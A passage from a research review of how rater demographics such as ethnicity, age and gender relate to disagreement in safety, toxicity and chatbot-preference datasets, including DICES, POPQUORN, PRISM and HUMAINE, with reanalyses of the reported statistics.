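Homan and colleagues conclude that ethnicity matters only in combination with other factors, such as gender or the severity of the content. Their simpler model contradicts this, since three of the ethnic differences in the table above are clear without any combinations. In the model with combinations, the row labelled "South Asian" compares only South Asian and White men with the same education in the first round of data collection. That narrower difference is uncertain, at 1.27 (0.82–2.00).

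Some combinations of gender and ethnicity add detail. White women flagged slightly more than White men (an effect of 1.27). East Asian women flagged less than East Asian men (0.59), and the gap between South Asian women and men was in the same direction as among White raters but larger (1.99). When these gender effects are compared with the effect among White raters, the interval for East Asian raters narrowly excludes no difference, while the interval for South Asian raters includes it.

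This may help explain why Asian women agreed so little with each other in GRASP. If the nine women in that group included both East and South Asians, the label combined people with opposite tendencies. Finer categories would then explain more of the disagreement.

Adding demographic combinations hardly improved prediction. Homan and colleagues estimated how well each model would predict a verdict that was left out of its data. The combinations raised the typical probability that the model assigned to the actual verdict by about 0.03%, and they acknowledge that predictive power was roughly the same. But the test leaves out only one verdict at a time, so the model can already estimate a rater's leniency from their hundreds of other verdicts. Demographics are more likely to help with raters who are entirely absent from the model's data, and researchers have since tested neural networks trained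 on DICES on that task.

### Which content divides the groups

The third round of data collection contained more unsafe conversations than the first, and flagging rose more among Black, Latine and South Asian raters than among White raters. Homan and colleagues suggested that raters of colour might be more sensitive to harmful content. Because the two rounds also used largely different raters, the researchers tested this idea on the 656 conversations whose severity experts had rated.

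The clearest result was for Indigenous raters, whose estimated chance of calling a conversation unsafe rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, compared with a rise of only 11 percentage points for White raters. The Indigenous estimate comes from ten people. Black raters showed no extra sensitivity to severity (0.99, 0.87–1.12), and the extra sensitivity of South Asian and Latine raters was small and uncertain.

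Raters who differ in sensitivity to severity differ in taste, because sensitivity affects which conversations a rater objects to most. Two models gave each rater their own sensitivity, and one of them also let average sensitivity vary by ethnicity. This reduced the variance of the individual sensitivities by only about 5%, a change far smaller than its uncertainty. Both models appear to use the same verdicts, so this comparison is cleaner than the one for leniency. It suggests that ethnicity explains very little of why some raters react more strongly to severe content.

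### Limits of the design

Even a panel of a hundred raters includes few people from any one intersection of demographic groups. DICES-350 has seven Black men and four multiracial women. Prabhakaran and colleagues count two millennials among its 25 White raters and 18 in the oldest age band, which makes age and ethnicity hard to separate. They also count 34 raters in the youngest band and 42 in the oldest, while Aroyo and colleagues report 49 and 27 for the same panel. Homan and colleagues call it "staggering" that Indigenous raters without a college education were 3.1 times as likely to flag content, but the interval for that estimate runs from 0.8 to 15.7.

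The quality checks may also have removed real disagreement. Homan and colleagues inspected a rater's answers if they showed warning signs, such as unusually frequent disagreement with other raters. They removed people only after a manual review, but a sincere dissenter is more likely to fail one than someone who sides with the majority. DICES-350 also has only one verdict per rater on each conversation, so researchers can't use it to separate stable taste from noise. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that distinguishing sincere differences of belief from rater error needs more work.

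The conversations are also unusual because people wrote them to provoke the chatbot. About 22% of those in DICES-350 concern race, a topic on which ethnic groups are especially likely to differ. Groups might differ less over a recipe or a cover letter. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) introduces a dataset with a similar design for AI-generated images, in which raters from intersecting groups judged 1,000 prompts. It reports significant differences between groups that depend on the context, but those images also test perceptions of harm.

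Finally, calling a reply unsafe is different from preferring another reply. Raters applied the task's categories, which people can reasonably interpret differently. Homan, Serapio-García and Taylor (2023) note in *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* that people's understanding of safety varies with their identity, public opinion and how they interpret the law. Google's safety experts disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of the conversations in DICES-350, and in nearly all of these the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe".

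Much of what the multilevel model measures is leniency, which cancels out when a rater compares two replies. The group differences in DICES could therefore be considerably larger than the group differences in the preferences used to train a reward model. The DICES differences could also be smaller, if people who agree about what is unsafe want different things from the safe replies.

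## Regressions of offensiveness and toxicity ratings on rater characteristics

Most datasets that record raters' demographics have far fewer ratings per text than DICES, so researchers pool the texts and use regression to estimate how much each characteristic raises or lowers a rating.

### Race and age in POPQUORN

Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, introduced POPQUORN, a dataset covering four language tasks. For one of these, they recruited 262 people through a service that provides samples matching the US population in sex, age and race. Each person rated the offensiveness of about 50 Reddit comments from 1 to 5, which produced 13,036 ratings of 1,500 comments. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.29, so the raters agreed more than chance would predict but still disagreed a great deal.

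The regression gives each comment its own average level, so a coefficient is the difference, in points, between one group's ratings and a reference group's ratings of the same comments.

| Group | Reference group | Coefficient | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | Asian | 0.184 | 0.045 |
| Hispanic | Asian | −0.405 | 0.078 |
| White | Asian | −0.104 | 0.038 |
| Aged 25–29 | Youngest band | −0.185 | 0.043 |
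| Aged 30–34 | Youngest band | −0.165 | 0.041 |
| Aged 60–64 | Youngest band | 0.309 | 0.050 |
| Over 65 | Youngest band | 0.117 | 0.042 |
| Non-binary | Men | −0.235 | 0.060 |
| Women | Men | −0.022 | 0.020 |
| Graduate degree | High school | 0.052 | 0.029 |

All but the last two coefficients here are more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Pei and Jurgens conclude that Black raters found the same comments more offensive than any other racial group did, and that people over 60 found them more offensive than middle-aged people did.

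The race result may partly reflect differences in how people use a scale. In POPQUORN's politeness task, a separate set of 506 raters scored emails from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning "more polite", and Black raters again gave higher scores. A habit of choosing higher numbers would produce both results without any difference in sensitivity to offence.

Pei and Jurgens also correlated each racial group's average scores with the comments' original offensiveness scores from an earlier project. The correlation was 0.66 for White raters and about 0.4 for Black and Asian raters, and they infer that the original annotators were probably White. But if about three quarters of the new raters were White, a comment's White average combines six or seven ratings, while its Black or Asian average usually combines only one or two. With an alpha of 0.29, averaging so few ratings would by itself lower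 the correlation from 0.66 to between 0.4 and 0.5.

### How much variance the characteristics explain

None of these coefficients shows how much of the disagreement demographics explain. Hu and Collier used the same kind of regression to estimate this for two POPQUORN tasks and eight other sets of ratings. They report shares of the total variance. The last column below excludes the variance their models attribute to the texts, so it gives the share of the disagreement that demographics explain.

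| Ratings | Share of total variance | Share of disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Social-Chem-101: acceptability of actions | 9.7% | 14.6% |
| Kumar and colleagues: toxicity of comments | 10.6% | 14.0% |
| SBIC: social bias in posts | 3.1% | 11.4% |
| EPIC: irony in replies | 9.1% | 11.3% |
| Annotators with Attitudes: toxicity of tweets | 4.5% | 10.4% |
| Diaz and colleagues: sentiment of tweets | 3.6% | 5.1% |
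| POPQUORN: offensiveness | 2.9% | 4.1% |
| NLPositionality: toxicity | 1.7% | 2.9% |
| POPQUORN: politeness | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| NLPositionality: acceptability of actions | 0.5% | 1.0% |

Hu and Collier's summary that rater characteristics explain less than 10% of the variance in most datasets is accurate for total variance. Rater characteristics explain more than 10% of the disagreement in half of the datasets, but less than 15% in all of them.

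The figures are low partly because seven of the ten regressions included only standard demographics. Hu and Collier suggest that unrecorded personality traits, moral and political beliefs and life experiences account for some of the remaining variance. They also suggest that judging a tweet leaves more room for interpretation than answering a well-tested survey question. Some of the remaining variance must also be noise. Hu and Collier's regressions also miss any effect that depends on the text or on a combination of characteristics.

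Chance inflates these figures, especially in small samples. When Hu and Collier repeated the regression on 600 instances from Kumar and colleagues' data, the characteristics appeared to explain 20% of the total variance, nearly twice the figure for the full dataset. The inflation depends on the number of raters as well as the number of ratings, but Hu and Collier list only how many raters judged each text, so it's hard to tell how much of each figure is due to chance.

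### The exception is a vote

For comparison, Hu and Collier ran a regression on how 2,728 Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election, and the voters' characteristics explained 71.9% of the variance. Everyone answered the same question, so all of that variance is disagreement between voters. The highest comparable figure for text ratings is 14.6%.

The predictors of the vote included attitudes and behaviour as well as demographics. Hu and Collier attribute the high share to political polarisation but don't break it down by variable. Party affiliation is the most likely reason. American National Election Studies' *ANES 2012 Time Series Study* (2016), the survey they used, lists political affiliation among its demographic variables, alongside age and education. *Age, Income, Partisanship, Racial Attitudes and the Trump Vote in 2016* (2017) reports that partisanship had the largest effect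 in models of the 2016 election. Asking people which party they support is close to asking how they vote, so we can't infer much from the 71.9% about how well age, race or gender alone would predict the vote.

### Whether persona prompting gains follow the explained share

Persona prompting means telling a language model to answer as a person with stated characteristics. Hu and Collier tested whether persona prompting helps more when those characteristics explain more of the variance in ratings. They first took 600 instances from each of four text datasets and asked six large models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, to predict individual ratings with and without the rater's characteristics.

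| Dataset | Variance the characteristics explain in the sample | Average change in the models' R-squared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annotators with Attitudes | 3% | +0.06 |
| POPQUORN politeness | 3% | −0.02 |
| EPIC | 9% | +0.01 |
| Kumar and colleagues | 20% | −0.01 |

The gains did not correspond to the share of variance that rater characteristics explained. On the dataset with the largest average gain, most of it came from one model, the basic version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, whose R-squared rose from 0.17 to 0.40. The R-squared of the other five models fell by about 0.01 on average. Characteristics that explain 3% of the variance can't account for Llama 2's increase. The longer prompt probably changed how that model used the rating scale.

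Persona prompting brought the predictions an average of 0.22 points closer to the ratings on Kumar and colleagues' data. In a follow-up with four of the models, it helped most on texts where raters disagreed often but only by about a point. A model could improve on these texts by moving a prediction from 3 to 4. The models rarely made the large changes needed when one rater found a comment harmless and another found it extremely toxic.

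Hu and Collier then used 21 questions from the 2012 election survey, on topics from same-sex marriage to the president's handling of the economy. They paired each question with two sets of characteristics and had the models predict the answers of 600 respondents. Here, the more variance a regression explained, the more the models' predictions explained. One of the best models explained about 81% as much variance as the regression did. Where the regression explained less than 10% of the variance, the predictions often explained almost none.

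Since rater characteristics explain less than 10% of the variance in most of the text datasets, Hu and Collier conclude that persona prompting can't reliably simulate different raters on such tasks. They tested models from 2023. A stronger model might use combinations of characteristics that a simple regression ignores, but it couldn't recover information that the characteristics don't contain.

### Why the significant coefficients disappeared

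Maurer and colleagues reanalysed POPQUORN and found that no rater characteristic had a reliable effect of its own on offensiveness ratings. Their method included rater intercepts, like those in the DICES model. Pei and Jurgens's original model had intercepts for comments but not for raters.

Without rater intercepts, the regression overstates its precision because it treats a person's 50 ratings as independent, even though that person's leniency affects all of them.

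The size of the error depends on the number of ratings per person, m, and the within-rater correlation, ρ. This is the correlation between two ratings by the same person once the effects of the comments and the demographics are removed. Standard errors that ignore the rater are too small by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 50 ratings per person and an assumed correlation of 0.2 between them, standard errors grow by a factor of √(1 + 49 × 0.2) = √10.8, or about 3.3. The coefficient for Black raters is then 1.2 standard errors from zero instead of 4.1. Even the strongest result, for people aged 60 to 64, drops from 6.2 standard errors to 1.9, just short of significance.

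Maurer and colleagues' own check shows that the assumed correlation is about right. They fitted the same conventional regression with and without rater intercepts.

| Comparison | Without rater intercepts (standard error) | With rater intercepts (standard error) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black vs Asian | 0.183 (0.045) | 0.187 (0.160) |
| Hispanic vs Asian | −0.406 (0.078) | −0.397 (0.279) |
| White vs Asian | −0.105 (0.038) | −0.099 (0.135) |
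| Non-binary vs men | −0.235 (0.060) | −0.229 (0.215) |
| Aged 25–29 vs over 65 | −0.300 (0.045) | −0.297 (0.159) |
| Aged 60–64 vs over 65 | 0.196 (0.051) | 0.190 (0.180) |

The coefficients barely change, but the standard errors grow by a factor of about 3.6, and none of the demographic coefficients remains significant. The increase implies a within-rater correlation of 0.24, so for comparing groups, 50 ratings from one person provide about as much information as one rating from each of four people.

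Hu and Collier also tried adding rater intercepts but left them out because the estimates hardly changed. That was reasonable for their purpose, since the explained share depends on the coefficients, but the number of raters still limits how far we can trust that share. POPQUORN has 16 columns of demographic answers and about 246 usable raters, so random answers would explain roughly 1.1% of the total variance, more than a third of the 2.9% that Hu and Collier report. After subtracting that 1.1%, demographics explain perhaps a tenth of the variance in leniency.

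The problem probably extends beyond POPQUORN. Maurer and colleagues list three earlier regression studies of harmful language, none of which included rater intercepts. Some group differences remain when intercepts are included, such as the gap between South Asian and White raters in DICES.

### What survived in four datasets

Maurer and colleagues' main models go well beyond rater intercepts. Besides demographics and attitudes, they include features of the text, such as counts of slurs, along with interactions between pairs of rater characteristics and between rater characteristics and text features. That gives 455 candidate effects for POPQUORN and up to 1,652 for the largest dataset. (The paper's introduction puts the maximum at 5,264.)

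With 455 candidates and ordinary 90% intervals, about 45 would appear to matter by chance. To prevent this, Maurer and colleagues use a horseshoe prior, a statistical assumption that most effects are close to zero. It pulls small or uncertain estimates towards zero and leaves large, well-supported ones mostly unchanged. An effect "survives" if its 90% interval still excludes zero.

| Dataset | Raters | Ratings | Rater characteristics that survived in every model |
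| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| POPQUORN | 262 | 13,036 | None |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 1,385 | 17,693 | None |
| D3CODE | 4,309 | 139,379 | Concern for care |
| Kumar and colleagues | 10,958 | 221,087 | Two attitudes to the specific comment |

In POPQUORN, five of the seven surviving effects are text features, such as negative words and names of religious or national groups. The other two are interactions: older raters react more strongly to hateful words, and ratings of comments that name people differ by gender.

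In the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, raters scored social-media comments on a three-point scale. Of the 15 effects that survived in the analysis, 11 are text features. The clearest interaction between rater characteristics is between age and ideology. Older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. These differences partly cancel out, so a regression with a single coefficient for age could show no age effect.

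Another interaction survived heavy shrinkage but was spurious. It suggested that Hindu raters reacted differently to slang and misspellings. Maurer and colleagues traced this to sampling, because comments with many such words happened to have more Hindu raters, who tended to rate them as not hateful.

D3CODE contains toxicity ratings from people in several countries, with about 32 raters per comment. Maurer and colleagues split the raters randomly in half and fitted a model to each half. Care was the only rater characteristic that remained a predictor on its own in both models. It is a score from a questionnaire on moral values, and is high for people who consider protecting the vulnerable from harm very important. Care is a value, not a demographic characteristic. There is separate evidence on why values and attitudes often predict ratings better than demographics do.

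About half of the surviving effects in D3CODE appeared in both halves of the raters, including some interactions between demographics and the wording of a comment. This is good evidence that some of the effects are real, but both halves rated the same comments, so it doesn't show that the effects would hold for new comments. Egyptian raters' distinctive reaction to abusive words, for example, appeared in only one half.

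The fourth dataset is Kumar and colleagues' collection of comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan, which also had the highest share of total variance in Hu and Collier's study. Maurer and colleagues analysed three subsets, together about 16% of the data, each with its own raters and comments. Two characteristics remained in all three: whether the rater was fine with seeing the comment, and whether they thought it should be removed. Both are reactions to the comment rather than fixed characteristics of the rater, and it's unsurprising that someone who wants a comment removed also calls it toxic. These answers explain little about why people disagree, and they are useless for predicting how someone will rate a comment they haven't seen.

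### What a strict analysis can miss

With rater intercepts, the gap between Black and Asian raters in POPQUORN is not statistically significant, but it may still be real. The 95% interval runs from about −0.13 to 0.50 points, so the data are compatible with both no gap and a gap of half a point. Even unlimited ratings from the same people would shrink the standard error by only about 3%. An 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.187 points would require roughly 1,500 raters instead of 262.

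The choice of reference group also affects the uncertainty of the estimates. The conventional regression compares every racial group with Asian raters, who are few in a sample that mirrors the US population. Much of the uncertainty comes from that small group, and comparing Black and White raters directly would remove it. The gap between Black and White raters is 0.286 points. If White raters outnumber Asian raters by between five and ten to one, the published figures imply a standard error of roughly 0.10 to 0.12, so the gap is about 2.5 to 2.8 standard errors. Correcting for the six possible pairs of racial groups would make this result borderline, but of the demographic differences in POPQUORN, it is the most likely to be real.

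Maurer and colleagues' main model uses White raters as the reference group but does not show the difference. Shrinkage across the 455 candidate effects may have hidden a modest but real one. The model also includes interactions between race and other characteristics, so its coefficient for Black raters describes only those in the reference categories, such as men in full-time work. Maurer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is conservative.

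Group differences can also be confined to a few texts. In D3CODE, women may rate comments higher when they contain slurs related to prostitution. If women rated such comments one point higher than men did, the comments made up 5% of a dataset, and the groups otherwise agreed, the average gap would be 0.05 points. That is smaller than the standard error of 0.07 for women in POPQUORN once rater intercepts are included. A regression with a single coefficient for gender would miss this difference, even though it would matter to a moderator deciding what to do about those slurs.

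Interactions between rater characteristics and text features can detect such cases and are less exposed to differences in leniency. But individuals within a group can also differ in how strongly they react to a feature such as hateful words, and Maurer and colleagues didn't model those differences because the computation was infeasible. With 50 ratings per person, if the variance of individual reactions to one text feature were even 2% of the noise variance, the standard error for a group's reaction would be too small by a factor of about 1.4. Some of the surviving interactions might therefore disappear in a model that included these differences, just as the effects of race and age did when Maurer and colleagues added rater intercepts.

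## Preferences of different groups in conversations with chatbots

Researchers picked the texts that raters judged in DICES and POPQUORN. In PRISM and HUMAINE, people start their own conversations with several chatbots and judge the answers, which is closer to ordinary use. PRISM and HUMAINE both report that different groups favour different models, but as changes in rank, which are hard to convert into a share of disagreement.

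### How PRISM works

Kirk and colleagues collected the PRISM dataset in November and December 2023. They recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a company that supplies participants for online studies. The US and UK samples roughly match the census by age, gender and ethnicity, and the other participants came from 33 smaller national studies. The full dataset still skews White, Western and educated.

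Each participant was asked to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them and two about a subject that divides people around them. Up to four models from a pool of 21 answered the opening message, each in about 50 words or fewer. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100, and continued the conversation with the highest-scoring model. Participants held 8,011 conversations in total.

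### Which topics different groups raise

Kirk and colleagues grouped 70% of the opening messages into 22 topics by meaning. For each topic, they ran a regression to test whether a participant's gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity or religion predicted raising it, after controlling for the type of conversation. Of the coefficients, 11% were significant at the 99% level, compared with about 1% expected by chance.

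Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, and older people asked more about elections and travel. Black participants discussed climate change less than White participants did, and people from every other region asked about abortion less than Americans did. These results describe the topics people raised and don't measure which answers they preferred.

The groups' interests also overlap a great deal. Kirk and colleagues looked at small clusters of very similar messages and found that 84% had authors at least as diverse as random sampling would produce. Seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked some version of "Does God exist?". Participants who asked nearly the same question still preferred different answers.

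### How rankings move between regions

Kirk and colleagues ranked the models using 6,669 conversations by 1,246 people, with equal numbers of each conversation type. In their method, an imaginary person moves from model to model, usually to one that participants scored higher than the current model. The more time this person spends at a model in the long run, the higher it ranks. Because the method uses only comparisons, how leniently participants score has little effect on the ranking.

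Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among US participants, Llama 7B fell seven in Asia and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. Seven places is a lot, since a model's positions in two unrelated rankings of 21 models would differ by seven places on average. But these are among the largest moves Kirk and colleagues found, and the regional groups are small. The US and UK samples were meant to have at least 300 people each, which leaves at most about 900 for all the other regions. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces a dataset for aligning models with values in different countries, describes PRISM's national samples as too small for training country-specific models.

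Kirk and colleagues also ranked the models using 1,000 random samples of 100 people. The rankings were noisy, and preference was spread fairly evenly among the top ten models. A rough calculation suggests that chance could easily move a model a few places. In a sample of 100 people, each model appears in about 100 conversations, so a mid-ranked model's win rate has a standard error of nearly four percentage points. If the models' win rates were spread evenly from 35% to 65%, neighbouring models would be 1.5 points apart, and one standard error would equal two or three places. Chance would then move a given model by seven places about once in 200 samples. With 21 models and several regions, one such move would be unsurprising.

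Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, looked for the reasons behind two regional shifts by having a language model propose short principles that would reproduce participants' choices. In the region that favoured Mistral 7B, the principles called for concise answers, while in the region that disliked Llama, they often called for more detail. These results come from only 30 and 80 comparisons, respectively. The 30 also include only cases where someone from the region chose Mistral, so the same principle would emerge in any region if everyone who likes Mistral likes it for its brevity.

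### The 45% and the 0.06

Kirk and colleagues also tested what happens when a few people choose a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the US sample, had each group select the model it rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited the whole sample. Smaller groups were more likely to select a worse model. Groups of 100 men were also more likely to do so than representative groups of 100 people. The models selected by groups of 100 White people seemed to suit the whole sample better than those selected by representative groups, but left non-White participants worse off.

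In the US sample, participants chose the most popular model 45% of the time when it appeared alongside three randomly selected others. Choosing at random would give 25%. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model is likely to satisfy everyone. But the 45% doesn't measure disagreement between people. A model may give the best answer to one question and the third-best to another, so even participants with identical tastes would not always choose the same model.

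In PRISM's regression of scores on features of the responses, those features explained 6% of the variance (an R-squared of 0.06). Rater demographics were not among the predictors credited with this 6%. Longer answers, numbered lists and a closing question raised scores, while refusals, line breaks and phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" lowered them.

### HUMAINE's rank shifts

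For HUMAINE, Petrova and colleagues recruited 23,404 participants from 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics in the US and the UK. Participants chose a topic and sent every message to two anonymous models at once. After at least three turns, they picked an overall winner or declared a tie, and compared the models on four narrower qualities. The study covered 28 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

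A hierarchical model turns these choices into rankings. For each participant, it calculates model A's advantage over model B as

(skill of A − skill of B) + (group adjustments for A − group adjustments for B) / √3

A is more likely to win when its advantage is larger. Each model has one skill level for everyone and an adjustment for each age, ethnic and political group, and the analysis adds together the three adjustments that apply to a participant. The analysis is hierarchical because it also estimates the typical size of the adjustments for each characteristic and uses this to pull weakly supported adjustments towards zero. Petrova and colleagues then weight the groups to match the census.

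They define a rank shift as the absolute difference between a model's rank in one group and its overall rank, and they average the shifts for each characteristic.

| Characteristic | Groups | Average rank shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age | 3 in each country | 2.8 |
| Politics | 3 in the US, 5 in the UK | 1.5 |
| Ethnicity | 4 in each country | 1.3 |

Mistral's Magistral Medium, for example, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups. If we take its overall rank as third, its ranks in these four groups differ from that by 2, 2, 1 and 7 places, an average of 3. Two unrelated rankings of 28 models would differ by 9.3 places per model on average, so the age groups' rankings are still fairly similar.

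Petrova and colleagues don't report how far ranks would shift between randomly formed groups, but the shifts between political groups and between ethnic groups provide a rough substitute. These groups are similar in size to the age groups, so if all the shifts were due to chance, we'd expect the average shifts for the three characteristics to be closer together. Some of the age difference is therefore probably real. The comparison isn't exact, because the analysis pulls adjustments towards zero more strongly for characteristics that seem to matter less.

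All three authors work for Prolific, which recruited the participants and benefits commercially if developers decide they need demographically balanced samples. Petrova and colleagues presented the study at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and released the data, so other researchers can check the results.

### Why a rank shift is not an explained share

HUMAINE's model has no term for the individual. It estimates how the average preferences of age groups differ, but not how much people of the same age differ in their stable tastes, so it can't show what share of those tastes age explains. The data wouldn't allow it either, because the 119,890 judgments cover five questions per comparison, which makes only about 24,000 comparisons, or roughly one per participant. (This design does avoid the main problem in POPQUORN, where the analysis treated 50 ratings by one person as independent.)

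Ranks also depend on how closely matched the models are. In *Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025), 678 advertising and marketing professionals compared ideas from 16 models, and the best model would beat the worst only about 61% of the time. The models' Bradley–Terry scores span 0.45, so neighbouring models are 0.03 apart on average. At that spacing, a model that rose 2.8 places from the middle would beat an average rival 52% of the time instead of 50%. If half the raters ranked a model 2.8 places higher and the other half ranked it 2.8 places lower, group membership would explain less than 0.2% of the variance in choices.

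When models are far apart, by contrast, demographics can explain some of the variance in people's choices without changing the ranking. Suppose a strong model beats a weak one 90% of the time among older people and 75% among younger people. With equal numbers in each group, age explains about 4% of the variance in those choices, but neither model has to change rank. HUMAINE probably contains both situations, because Gemini 2.5 Pro leads clearly while many lower-ranked models are statistically indistinguishable.

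*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) instead measures how often two groups prefer opposite models in each pair on LMArena, a site where the public compares chatbots. This measure doesn't depend on the ranks of other models, but it is also sensitive to close contests. If everyone considered two models equally good, two groups would still favour opposite models about half the time by chance.

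In HUMAINE, Petrova and colleagues also report that combinations of two characteristics account for 7% to 50% of the variance between the average tie rates of demographic groups, such as older Republicans. This is not a share of the variance in individual choices. The largest deviation in the US was 2.0 percentage points, which chance could easily produce, because the tie rate in a typical combination of 400 to 650 observations has a standard error of 1.2 to 1.6 points.

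The share of ties rose from 9.7% among the youngest participants to 12.5% among the oldest. Petrova and colleagues describe this as a 29% rise in indecisiveness, but age explains only about 0.1% of the variance in whether someone declares a tie.

### Studies that find smaller differences

In the Creativity Benchmark, every rater judged responses to set briefs for well-known and emerging brands. Raters in Australia and the UK tended to prefer DeepSeek Chat, while Americans favoured OpenAI's o3, which ranked lower in the other two countries. Model rankings did not differ significantly by age or gender. Bhat and colleagues, who work for the company Springboards.ai, warn that subgroup rankings may be unstable because most head-to-head comparisons between models are so close. The raters share a profession, and the ideas they judged were under 50 words long, so the study may understate how much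 preferences would differ among the general public.

Candello, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses*, tested a model that rewrites harmful chatbot answers. Fifty-seven employees of one multinational company compared original answers with rewritten ones and chose the rewritten version 67% of the time. Location, first language and experience with AI had no significant effect on this overall preference. Native English speakers chose the rewritten version 69% of the time and other participants 64%, so first language explains about 0.2% of the variance in choices.

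The three fairness items gave a different result. Participants chose the rewritten answer 88% of the time, but Candello and colleagues report that non-native speakers were 85% less likely to choose it. This must mean 85% lower odds, because an 85% lower probability would be incompatible with the overall 88%. Those odds imply that native speakers chose the rewritten answer about 96% of the time and non-native speakers about 77%. First language would then explain about 8% of the variance.

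That is a much larger share, but it comes from only 171 choices by 57 colleagues. If the effect is real, it is another group difference confined to a few items. The items mattered far more than first language. On the items about removing harm, participants chose the rewritten answer 98% of the time when the topic was moral values and 9% when it was patriotism.

### Differences within and between countries

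Before building Community Alignment, Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people through the polling company YouGov, with a nationally representative sample of 3,000 in each of the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as travel recommendations or a wedding toast, and chose one of four answers to each. For most requests, two answers leaned towards opposite ends of a value dimension, one was balanced and one was a chatbot's default answer.

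Two dimensions made up 70% of the survey. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. Researchers derived both from the World Values Survey, where they explain much of the difference between countries on questions about God, abortion and national pride. In the chatbot survey, they explained no variation between the five countries, while people within each country varied widely. Zhang, Milli and colleagues suggest this may be because the requests were everyday and non-political. Country may still matter for other requests, but a gap between countries in an opinion survey doesn't guarantee a similar gap in what people want from a chatbot.

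Some of the variation within countries must be noise. Zhang, Milli and colleagues score each choice as 0, 0.5 or 1 and average a person's choices on each dimension. If the two dimensions were equally common, each average would combine about seven choices at most. If people picked at random among the three scored answers, their averages would then also centre on "balanced", with a standard deviation of at least 0.15. Testing how well each person's choices on half the requests predict their choices on the other half would show how much of the spread reflects stable values.

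Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested whether the narrow range of values in chatbots' usual answers hides such differences. They replaced PRISM participants' choices with those of a language-model judge that always favoured one kind of value, such as traditional values, and trained models on these choices. The trained models expressed the favoured values little more often than before. When the researchers used new, deliberately varied answers, the trained models beat the original models on those values about 70% to 90% of the time. PRISM's answers may therefore have given religious and secular participants, for example, few chances to disagree.

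For the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang, Milli and colleagues had a model write several answers at once that represented diverse values. This makes differences in values easier to detect but may make them look larger than they would with the answers chatbots normally give.

### What free choice of prompts does

When everyone writes their own prompts, two people almost never judge the same answers, so researchers can only compare how often each group prefers a model. A difference between groups may reflect their tastes, the topics they ask about, or both.

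Suppose a model wins 60% of its comparisons on travel and 40% on everything else, regardless of who is judging. If 30% of older people's prompts and 10% of younger people's are about travel, the model wins 46% of the time among older people and 42% among younger people. In a ranking where scores are as close as in the Creativity Benchmark, that difference would move the model about five places, even though the two groups have identical tastes.

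PRISM suggests that both parts of this example are realistic. Its older participants asked more about travel, and the model rankings depended on the subject. Zephyr 7B did well in conversations on controversial subjects but not in those where participants could choose any subject, while Claude 2 did the opposite. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge the problem and reduce it by balancing the types of conversation, but groups can still raise different topics within each type. HUMAINE's conversations ranged from health and sport to cooking, but its statistical model has no term for topic.

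Whether this is a flaw depends on the purpose. A company choosing one model for older customers should account for their interest in travel, because they will ask the model about it. But a reward model receives the prompt, so it can learn that some answers work better for travel questions without being given anyone's age. It would have to compromise between the groups only if they preferred different answers to the same prompt.

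Letting raters choose their own topics can also hide differences in their preferences. Religious and secular people might strongly disagree about how a chatbot should discuss faith, but if one group seldom raises the subject, the disagreement will barely affect that group's rankings.

The studies with set prompts mostly found smaller group differences, as we'd expect if topics caused some of the shifts in PRISM and HUMAINE. But their raters, tasks and models also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of topic. Community Alignment is a better test because its raters judged answers to both their own prompts and shared ones. If groups differ much less on the shared prompts, topics probably account for much of the difference on the raters' own prompts.

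## Predicting individual raters from their demographics

A regression describes raters whose scores are already in the data, but a developer who wants to set a chatbot's defaults by age or country has to predict the judgments of people who haven't rated anything yet. To test whether demographics help, researchers train a model to predict the label each rater gives each text. They give the model the text alone, the text plus the rater's demographics, or the text plus the rater's ID number, then compare the predictions on data held back from training.

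### Known raters and new raters

When researchers hold back texts, the model has been trained on other ratings by everyone in the test, but when they hold back raters, it has to predict ratings by people who are not in its training data. In the earlier worked example with invented variances, a perfect model would explain the following shares of the variance in scores.

| Input | New texts, known raters | New raters |
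| --- | --- | --- |
| Text | 30% | 30% |
| Text and demographics | 36% to 70% | 36% |
| Text and rater ID | 70% | 30% |

Reaching 70% requires enough past ratings to learn each rater's leniency and tastes. A model that uses demographics can also reach 70% for raters it has already seen if their profiles are rare. When only one person in the data is a Black man in his sixties with a college degree, the model can learn his habits from his other ratings and use his profile like an ID number. The resulting gain doesn't show how well the model would predict other men with the same profile. Researchers have to test on new raters to find out whether demographics help predict ratings more generally.

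### Group layers and the ecological fallacy

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, used part of Kumar and colleagues' toxicity data: 111,780 ratings of 22,360 comments by 5,002 people. They reduced the five-point ratings to "toxic" or "non-toxic" and compared three models:

- In the baseline, one language model reads every comment, and each rater has a separate final layer that produces their label.
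- The demographic model adds a layer for each group between the language model and the raters' own layers. All women's labels pass through one such layer, for example, and all men's through another.
- The control has the same extra layers but assigns raters to groups at random, keeping the group sizes. It shows how much of any gain comes from simply having a larger network.

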